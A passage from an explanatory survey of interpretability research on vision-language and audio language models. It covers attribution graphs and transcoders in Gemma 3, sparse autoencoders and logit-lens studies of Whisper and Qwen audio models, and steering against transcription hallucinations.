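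If the user had asked about the man's hat and the head's weight on the sleeve had fallen to 0.01, the edge would have shrunk from 1.5 to 0.06. The word "shirt" was therefore decisive, yet it may have almost no edge of its own to "Yellow," because it affected the answer through the head's weight, which the method holds fixed.

Attribution graphs of text models have the same gap, but it probably matters more with images. Answering a question about a picture largely consists of finding the few relevant tokens among hundreds of visual ones, and the graph doesn't explain how the model selects them. Freezing the attention weights also means that each edge predicts only the effects of small changes. A large change to a visual feature also changes the keys, which may redirect attention, so researchers have to test it by running the model again.

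The graph also begins at the visual tokens, so strictly speaking, Yang and colleagues traced the computation from those tokens to the answer and left out the vision encoder. They made rollout maps of the encoder, but report that these sometimes miss the relevant region.

### Mars, a sea otter and a sixth finger

Gemma 3 4B's language model has 34 layers. Yang and colleagues gave each transcoder 163,840 features, of which 48 can be active at a time. They report that features that respond to both how a thing looks and what it means in text appear only from about layer 20, and that most earlier features belong to one modality. Some features for simple content seem to be exceptions, since in a picture of a sum they found low-layer features that stood for a number between 0 and 5.

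The clearest example starts with a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet." A general feature for planets feeds into more specific ones. These lead to a feature for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance, which contributes most to the output. The planet also activates features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture contains neither.

To test the circuit, they traced the same prompt with a picture of Earth. In the Mars run, they then switched off the middle-layer features for the look of Mars and switched on those they had found for Earth. An edit sets a feature to a target value $v$ by adding the difference along its decoder direction,

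$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d .$$

The later features and the final output both changed to ones related to Earth. The features that Yang and colleagues named as visual Earth features can therefore cause the model to answer as if the image showed Earth. They judged the effects by inspection, so the experiment doesn't show how often such edits work. They also ran their edits on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers, which only approximates the original.

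An image of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. Yang and colleagues conclude from cases like the sea lion feature that the language model keeps its own partly visual representation space deep into the network. This fits the separate circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found in the larger Gemma model.

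The most instructive case is an error in which the model sees a picture of a hand with six fingers and completes the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is" with 5. In the graph, the visual tokens activate features for the look of a hand together with the number five, and these features lead directly to the output "5." The model appears to recognize a hand and give the usual number without counting. The score for "6" is no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

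What happened to the sixth finger is less clear. In the main text, Yang and colleagues describe visual features for "6" as suppressed, but in the supplement they report finding no feature for six, or for six objects, anywhere in the graph. In other pictures they had found a feature for groups of three, so the language model can represent at least some counts. They therefore lean toward thinking that the vision encoder never represented the extra finger properly, but allow that the language model may have ignored it. The graph isn't enough to tell which is right, because it starts after the encoder and contains only the strongest features. Training a probe to predict the number of fingers from the visual tokens would be a more direct test.

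Such explanations may be less reliable than they seem, because the people who named the features knew what the picture showed. In several cases, the researchers also added 20 to 100 pictures of the same subject to the examples they used. With 30 extra pictures of sea otters, many features will appear to concern sea otters. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several kinds of interpretability method, including causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For the Mars circuit, that could mean switching on equally strong features from an unrelated picture, or asking people to name features without seeing the traced image.

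### What one graph costs

Yang and colleagues report the computing time for each stage on Nvidia H100 chips.

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | 8 chips for about 60 hours |
| Attention maps for 28,000 images | 2 chip-hours and about 2 terabytes of storage |
| One attribution graph for a simple question | 20 chip-minutes |
| Collecting examples for about 1,000 features in one graph | 20 chip-hours |

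Calculating the graph therefore takes little work compared with finding out what its features mean. The last figure covers only collecting the examples. People still have to inspect them, then name the features and group them by hand.

Part of this difficulty comes from images. In a text, one token and its surroundings are often enough to suggest what a feature responds to, so a paragraph of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of useful examples. A picture gives Gemma 256 visual tokens, but they overlap so much that Yang and colleagues estimate that together they may be no more useful than a single text token. In that case, the 7.2 million visual tokens from 28,000 pictures would amount to only 28,000 examples.

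Other problems come from the transcoders. Many of the active visual features are near-duplicates, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to training a separate transcoder for each layer. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as ten features. A large share of the features in the early layers almost never became active, even though these layers probably hold colors, patterns and textures that the researchers could not identify. They suggest that these layers may need far more features or may just be carrying densely packed vectors from the encoder. Better transcoders might reduce both problems. Yang and colleagues also studied only one model, and they suspect that its two-way attention between visual tokens made the tracing harder.

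Text-only models have also proven hard to explain in full. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that this has proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because of this difficulty and partly because it sees a growing need to investigate misbehavior by current models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse engineering. A vision-language model whose full computation nobody can trace is therefore in much the same position as a text model of its size.

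Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, is more optimistic. It argues that people can now understand most single neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers could trace circuits through the model's own neurons without training transcoders, although they would still have to explain how attention chooses between positions.

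### Lower error with images in the training data

One result from Yang and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that images are harder. They trained one set of transcoders on text alone and another on text and images, and measured the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true output of the feed-forward layer, $\hat y_i$ the transcoder's version and $\bar y$ the average output. The set with images had the lower error in every layer, with the largest difference in the middle ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual features add constraints which make the model's vectors easier to explain.

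This counts against a simple version of the claim, that visual vectors are too complicated for a sparse dictionary. But each set was tested on its own kind of data, so the two errors refer to different vectors. Visual tokens repeat each other, and repeated vectors are easy to reconstruct. The FVU formula, which divides squared error by variance, may also favor mixed data. Suppose text outputs and image outputs each have a variance of 1 around their own average, and the transcoder's squared error is 0.2 for both. The FVU for either kind alone is 0.2. If the two averages lie 2 apart and the data contain equal numbers of each kind, each average is 1 away from the combined mean, which adds 1 to the variance. The total variance is then 2, and the FVU falls to 0.1 even though the transcoder reconstructs text and images no better than before.

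A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that people can name the features. The transcoders reconstructed mixed data well, but most of the interpretation work still went into the visual features.

### Do transcoders find the right patches?

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, built on this work with the same Gemma model and compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders. They applied both to the output of the feed-forward layers, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. To estimate how much a patch contributes to a word in a caption, they multiplied each feature's activation $f_i$ by the effect of its decoder direction on the word's score, and combined the results over features and layers:

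$$S = \sum_{\ell,i} f_i^{\ell}\,\big(d_i^{\ell}\cdot g^{\ell}\big),$$

where $g^{\ell}$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's output.

In the example captions, removing the ten image patches that transcoders ranked highest lowered the word's probability more than removing the ten that autoencoders ranked highest. The transcoders' patches also lay more often on what the word named. These examples don't establish how large or consistent the advantage is.

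Within one layer, the sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$ in the formula is the reconstructed output without its fixed offset. Transcoders and autoencoders reconstruct the same output about equally well, leaving 4.9 and 4.8 percent of the variance unexplained, respectively. If a patch's score is a plain sum over features and both methods use the same gradient, the two methods' maps can differ only through reconstruction errors and offsets, so comparing them would reveal little about which method better captures what a layer does. The clearer advantage of transcoders is that their features connect a layer's input to its output, so researchers can link them into a graph.

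Damianos and colleagues also paired an unrelated photograph with questions that don't need a picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the patches with the highest scores hardly changed the answers, and the graphs had very few links from visual tokens to the output. The second result is more useful, because removing any patches should make little difference when the model doesn't need the picture, even if a poor method chose them. Many links from visual tokens, however, would have shown that the tracing method finds visual causes where there are none.

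Finally, they tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. They took 150 answers to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark, of which GPT-5 had labeled 100 as hallucinated, and described each answer's graph with five numbers. Three of these numbers showed small but statistically significant differences between the hallucinated answers and the rest.

| Property of the graph | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
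|---|---|---|
| Average distance between linked tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature contributions | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

A simple classifier using all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, so it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68 percent of the time. Guessing should give 0.50, although the study's random baseline scored 0.55. Because there are so few cases, the 95 percent interval is wide, about 0.59 to 0.77 by a standard approximation. The signal is probably real but too weak to use as a detector. It may also just reflect the lengths of the question and answer, which affect the distance between linked tokens. A classifier given only these lengths would be a useful comparison.

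### Learning from images can change how a model reads text

A circuit that researchers have mapped in a language model may change when developers add vision. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this from a task in which the model has to link items in a text. The text mentions a "red circle and green triangle," then labels the circle item A and the triangle item B, and the model has to identify the red item.

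A model can find which object is red in two ways. With positional binding, it identifies red as belonging to the first object, then retrieves the item in that position. With symbolic binding, it copies "red" into the vector for the circle, then finds the circle by searching for "red". Positional binding works until the list is longer than any in the model's training data.

Buzeta and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer on lists of up to eight objects. They continued its training with pictures of the colored shapes in place of the first list, and then with a mixture of pictures and text, still with at most eight objects. Because a picture can take up 196 tokens, this training also exposed the model to longer sequences, which was a possible confound. To control for this, they inserted meaningless tokens, which the model could not attend to, into the text. The table shows the accuracy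 on text lists with more than eight objects.

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists | Main way of binding |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | Positional |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% | Mostly positional |
| Text and images | 69.5% | Symbolic |
| Text and images with noise tokens | 83.6% | Symbolic |

Noise tokens alone produced 20.3 of the 32.3 points that images added. Exposure to longer sequences could therefore explain much of the improvement, but not all of it, because images still added 26.1 points when both models had noise tokens.

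To identify which binding method each model used, the researchers patched activations between pairs of inputs for which the two methods would give different answers. They then traced the circuits with attention knockout and linear probes. In the models trained on images, a probe could read an object's color at the token for its shape, which was much harder in the text-only model. Some models then used the color to find the item and others used the shape, depending on the image encoder and the random starting weights. This is closer to a complete trace than any available for Gemma, but the models are tiny and every token in the task has a known role.

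Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage positional binding because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help with the task. They found a similar shift in Alibaba's Qwen models. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 76.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for the language model it builds on. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding was higher in the vision-language version in all three generations they tested, rising from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen3 but only from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5. The text-only versions already relied more on symbolic binding, so here vision training strengthened an existing method instead of replacing one with another. The developers may also have changed other parts of the training, so images may account for only some of the difference.

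## Are audio models hard to interpret for the same reasons?

Sound enters a language model through much the same steps as a picture. When someone uploads a 30-second recording and asks what the speaker says, many audio models process the recording with the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system.

The recording starts as a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements. Whisper uses 16,000 measurements per second, or 480,000 for the whole recording. It converts them into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment, with one column every 10 milliseconds. Two small layers then merge neighboring columns, which turns 3,000 columns into 1,500 vectors called frames, or 50 per second. A word that lasts 0.3 seconds covers about 15 frames. In the encoder's transformer layers, every frame can exchange information with every other frame.

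A connector then converts the frames into audio tokens for the language model and usually shortens the sequence. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of one token in three models, and the other columns are calculated from those lengths.

| Vectors from | Length of one | Number in 30 seconds | Number in a 0.3-second word |
|---|---|---|---|
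| Whisper's encoder | 20 ms | 1,500 | 15 |
| Qwen2-Audio's connector | 40 ms | 750 | 7.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal's connector | 80 ms | 375 | 3.75 |
| SALMONN's connector | 340 ms | 88 | 0.9 |

A Qwen2-Audio token covers less time than almost any single speech sound, while a SALMONN token covers three or four sounds and can include parts of two words. Neither token has a row in a vocabulary table, because speech enters the model through an encoder and an adapter, as *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes.

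Neural audio codecs, which compress sound into discrete codes and rebuild the sound from them, could supply a table. But Mimi, a codec from the French lab Kyutai, describes each 80 milliseconds of sound with eight codes, each from a list of 2,048, which allows $2^{88}$ combinations. Most of these codes only correct errors left by earlier ones, so they mean little alone. Developers can also use a codec without giving the language model its codes. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes a model in which several transformer layers make vectors from Mimi more like text before they enter Qwen2.5.

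### Where sound differs from pictures

Audio has some advantages for researchers. Its tokens form a single sequence in time order, whereas listing an image's patches row by row separates patches that touch. Speech can also be labeled in unusual detail. Given a transcript, alignment software can find where each word and speech sound starts and ends, so researchers can label nearly every frame. But a transcript doesn't cover music or traffic, and for those sounds researchers often have only a tag for the whole clip.

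Overlapping sounds also add together, whereas an object in a photograph hides what is behind it. When someone says "I'm fine" next to a road, the same audio frames contain the words, the speaker's voice and mood, and the traffic noise, so cropping can't isolate any of them.

Inspecting audio examples also takes longer. A person can scan twenty photographs at a glance but has to play twenty clips one after another. At two seconds per clip, playing twenty clips for each of an autoencoder's 6,144 features would take 68 hours, not counting replays.

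### Reading audio tokens as words

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues compared audio tokens with the language model's input table, using 1,000 transcribed recordings in each of 12 languages. For each token $q$, they found the table row $e_j$ with the highest

$$\cos(q - m,\; e_j - m),$$

where $m$ is the average row. They then sorted the spoken words by what the matching entries had in common with them. A word could match exactly, match in translation, match roughly in meaning, or match in sound, which required more than half of its speech sounds in the right order.

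In one French sentence, "mort" returned "died," and "mardi" (Tuesday) returned "Sunday," which counted as a match in meaning. In Phi-4-Multimodal, "mari" (husband) returned "mixtures," "aris" and "ari," which match only in sound.

At most half of the words fit any category. For the words that did, SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper encoders, often represented the meaning, mostly in English even when the speaker used another language. Phi-4-Multimodal mostly represented the sound. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the models differ because Whisper also learned to translate speech into English, while Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe. Their explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways.

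Some of the matches in sound may be accidental, especially in Qwen2-Audio, where each word has several tokens and so several chances to match. The tool may also be partly responsible for the unreadable half, because subtracting the average word vector doesn't remove what all audio tokens have in common. A shared component of this kind caused the hubs that spoiled LatentLens's results on some image models.

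Linear probes provide evidence that the tokens contain more information than their nearest words show. The table gives the probes' accuracy on vectors averaged over a word or a single speech sound.

| Model | Words, before connector | Words, after | Speech sounds, before | Speech sounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 78.3% | 69.7% | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| SALMONN | 52.9% | 38.8% | 84.3% | 69.7% |
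| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12.3% | 32.3% | 30.8% | 32.4% |

In all three models, similarities in meaning between whole sentences were easier to read after the connector than before it.

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked deeper into the network by applying the logit lens at the audio positions of the 48-layer Qwen3-Omni. (A different group sorted LLaVA's visual tokens.) They kept each question and its four options fixed and changed only the sound. For each option, they took the best rank its first token reached at any audio position in layers 17 to 38, and counted the best-ranked option as the lens's answer. Over 140 clips, that answer was right 40.0 percent of the time with the real sound, 32.2 percent with another clip of the same kind, and 21.8 percent with silence. Guessing would give 25 percent.

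The sound clearly affects the result, but the words are hard to read. Even with the real clip, the right answer had a median rank of 2,297 among 152,064 vocabulary entries. In the examined clips, only 4 to 30 percent of audio positions carried the relevant concept.

The control is necessary because, in the early layers, the lens scored 38.0 percent with silence, almost as high as the 41.0 percent it scored with the real sound. Since the audio comes before the question, the written options can't have influenced the audio positions. The score on silence probably comes from words that the lens ranks highly for any input and that happen to be right more often than the alternatives.

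In one example from Fan and colleagues, the question is which president had to resign. The model's own transcript of the clip was garbled, but the lens returned "water" and "gate" at neighboring audio positions, as well as "scandal," "president" and "Nixon." Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of inference, though they acknowledge that a failed transcript doesn't prove the words were never spoken. A person could check whether they were by listening to the clip.

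The lens also returned words for things a transcript leaves out, such as the frustration in a sarcastic voice. Across 1,000 clips, the model's accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher when it answered questions from the sound than from its own written description of the sound.

To test causation, they took ten clips that the model got wrong after they erased the sound. Restoring the original vectors at the audio positions in layers 17 to 38 recovered nine of the ten correct answers, while restoring them only in later layers recovered none. Information about the sound had apparently moved to other positions by then, as often happens with images.

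### How models recognize a voice or an animal

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens at a text position instead. (They are not the group that traced circuits in Gemma 3.) They prompted three models with text such as "The speaker's gender is" and examined the vector at "is." They used 500 clips for each attribute and scored each layer by the share of clips for which the lens ranked the right label above the others. The table shows the models' final accuracy, averaged over three prompt formats.

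| Attribute | DeSTA2 | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 85.0% | 67.5% | 86.2% | 50% |
| Language | 91.5% | 88.7% | 90.5% | 12.5% |
| Emotion | 33.5% | 43.2% | 64.4% | 20% |
| Animal | 18.7% | 68.2% | 88.8% | 11% |

The score generally rose with depth for clips that a model got right, but it peaked in earlier layers and then fell sharply for clips that the model got wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that later layers degrade information that was available earlier.

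Part of this pattern follows from dividing the clips by whether the model answered correctly. An answer counts as correct when the right label ranks highest after the last layer, so the final score has to be 100 percent for the clips the model got right and zero for those it got wrong. Only a peak well above chance at an earlier layer, among the clips it got wrong, would suggest that the model lost information.

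They tried to recover this information by adding the vector from a high-scoring layer to the vector five layers later. This raised DeSTA2's accuracy on animals by roughly three percentage points, a relative gain of 16.3 percent. They tried several strengths for the added vector, and this gain is the best result on the test clips, so it may be somewhat inflated. Adding vectors from random layers worked less well.

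They also blocked attention from "is" to the audio. Accuracy dropped notably in most cases, so the earlier text tokens did not contain enough information to replace the direct route. In Qwen3-VL, by contrast, Salazar and colleagues found that blocking the direct route from the image did almost no harm. The models and tasks differ too much to attribute the contrast to sound itself.

### Context, loops and "white lice"

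Whisper's decoder generates the transcript and uses cross-attention to access the encoder's frames, a design closer to Flamingo than to LLaVA. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, which combines a Whisper encoder with a language model.

A linear probe on Qwen2-Audio's encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6 percent accuracy, while the full model was right 87.8 percent of the time when asked. Image encoders also outperformed the models built on them. Another probe distinguished four English accents with 97.0 percent accuracy. Researchers have to keep all recordings of one speaker in either the training data or the test data, as they do with the tokens of one photograph.

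To test how context affects transcription, Glazer and colleagues synthesized 700 sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of the expected "white rice." Whisper transcribed the expected word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then replaced activations in one component at a time with activations from white noise. Replacing encoder activations this way recovered the spoken word in 85.0 percent of Whisper's errors and 68.1 percent of Qwen2-Audio's.

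They conclude that the encoder already carries expectations about words as well as the sound. This fits their finding that probes on the encoder's last layer distinguished pairs of word categories, such as fruits and clothing, with 85.6 percent accuracy. The patching evidence alone is weaker. The totals seem to count an error as corrected if any of the many patches worked, and the scores for "rice" and "lice" may be so close that many disturbances would switch the transcript from one to the other. Ruling this out would require checking how often the same patches spoil a correct transcript.

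They also studied Whisper's tendency to get stuck in repetition, using 102 recordings that trigger it. Replacing the output of cross-attention in layer 23 of the decoder with that from a normal recording stopped 76 percent of the loops. Doing the same for a single head in layer 18 stopped 78.1 percent. Changes to self-attention or the feed-forward layers had no measurable effect. The fault therefore seems to lie in how the decoder reads the audio, although these figures are for the most effective components found in a large search.

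Another experiment skipped the encoder's last layers and passed frames from earlier layers straight to the decoder. When a speaker said he needed repose, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Qwen2-Audio produced the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, probably from memorized training data. In both cases, the model filled in missing information with fluent guesses.

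### Sparse autoencoders for sound

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, a speech model that learned without transcripts. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, 50 of them active per frame.

Researchers found features for laughter, sighs, whispering and the start or end of speech. They also labeled features with speech sounds and found that 92 percent of frames in Whisper and 89 percent in HuBERT had an active feature with the right label. This test is lenient, because a frame passes if any one of its active features has the right label.

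To test whether features separate sounds, the researchers used recordings of people saying the names of letters and removed the features that best distinguished "A." They had to remove about 19 percent of all features to erase "A," and the other vowels remained recognizable until they had removed more than 27 percent. The features are therefore somewhat specific, but each vowel is spread over many of them. According to the paper, removing a concept from a text model can take only tens of features.

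They repeated the training with a different random start and looked for features that were active on mostly the same inputs in both runs. In HuBERT, 70 percent of features in layer 10 and 51 percent in layer 12 had such a match, but only 7 percent in layer 1 did. The abstract's claim that over half the features are stable therefore holds only for some of the later layers. Vision encoders have the same stability problem, though Li measured it by the features' effects.

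Automatic labeling had a problem also seen with images. The researchers joined the moments when a feature was active into two-second clips and had a captioning model describe them. This worked for guitars and birdsong, but the model labeled a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking." The captioning model had learned mainly from music and environmental sounds, and splicing together fragments of speech probably made them harder to describe.

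Some of the same researchers then used the autoencoders to stop Whisper from transcribing speech that isn't there. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, selected the 10 or 25 features that best predicted such errors and shifted their activations $z$ in the opposite direction,

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar z,$$

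where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the selected features and 0 for the rest, $\bar z$ holds each feature's average activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

| Model | False speech on other sounds | English word errors (LibriSpeech clean) | Chinese character errors (FLEURS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Whisper small, steered | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
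| Whisper large-v3, steered | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% |

The edits clearly influenced the output, but they ruined Chinese transcription. The researchers attribute this partly to the autoencoders, which had not been trained on Chinese speech. Passing vectors through the autoencoders increased errors even without steering.

The first column also needs care because it counts a clip as false speech whenever Whisper's confidence thresholds would let a transcript through, without checking the text. Steering the small model's first layer lowered this rate to 0.89 percent, but English transcripts then contained more errors than words. A simpler method, which disables a few decoder heads, did about as well as the autoencoder method on one set of city noises. It cut the rate for large-v3 from 96 to 24 percent, while two versions of the autoencoder method cut it to 20 and 31 percent.

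### When sound and video disagree

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe the sights and sounds in 500 videos, half of which had a soundtrack from another video. A language model scored how well each description covered the real sounds. The average score was 60 percent with matching soundtracks and 23 percent with swapped ones. When the soundtrack was swapped, Qwen often described sounds that the visible objects might make.

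Yet the words the logit lens returned at the audio positions scored 61.4 percent. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the model represents the sounds but fails to use them. The comparison somewhat favors the logit lens, because a list of words from many positions has more chances to include the right sound than a short description does.

Attention knockout gives stronger evidence. When the researchers blocked the generated words from attending to the video in the final layers, descriptions of swapped sound improved by about 50 percent in relative terms. Blocking attention to the audio in those layers made the descriptions up to 50 percent worse, even though audio received almost no attention in the later layers. The attention weights were measured with a slightly different prompt, but this looks like another case where a small attention weight has a large effect.

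Two months later, *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the same model, using multiple-choice questions about videos of people speaking. Attention from the last position to the video rose sharply at layer 31, but most of it went to attention sinks. When the researchers blocked all text from attending to video and audio from that layer onward, accuracy barely changed, from 42.2 to 42.5 percent.

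Their other knockout experiments indicated that information from sound and video moves to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and then from those tokens to the last position, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues had found for images in LLaVA. When a prompt contained several images and sound clips, much of the information passed through the last of these items instead of the question, and some also passed through the answer options.

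Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the late integration found in the earlier study may reflect attention to sinks. This can't fully explain it, because blocking those late connections changed the descriptions. The task is a more likely reason. A model can prepare a one-letter answer at the question's tokens, but it may have to return to the video and audio for each part of a description. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (November 2026) uses a method better suited to descriptions, tracing the scores of the generated words across modalities.

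### Image findings that still need an audio test

Several of the most informative image experiments, most obviously LatentLens, don't seem to have an audio version yet. If audio tokens, like visual ones, resemble middle-layer representations of words more than entries in the input embedding table, then Ògúnrèmí and colleagues' estimate of the share of readable words is too low.

Attention sinks among audio tokens are also largely unexplored, since the sinks found in Qwen2.5-Omni were visual tokens. Vision encoders tend to produce unusually long vectors in areas of uniform background, so silent frames would be a natural place to look for audio sinks. There are also no transcoder graphs for audio like those for Gemma 3.

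Codec tokens have received little attention too. *AudioSAE* tried autoencoders on the codec EnCodec but left it out because the results were not sparse enough. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this gap, using accents as its test case.

The easiest gap to fill may be the lack of experiments that patch between two recordings differing in a single word. The experiment on Whisper's loops used activations from a normal recording, but the tests of unexpected words and of Qwen3-Omni used white noise or erased sound. Work on BLIP found that using noise can lead researchers to the wrong layers. Speech synthesis can produce "white rice" and "white lice" in the same voice and at nearly the same length, which is closer to swapping a word in a text than most photo edits are. If the replacement word were longer, it would shift all the later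 frames, and the two recordings would no longer line up.
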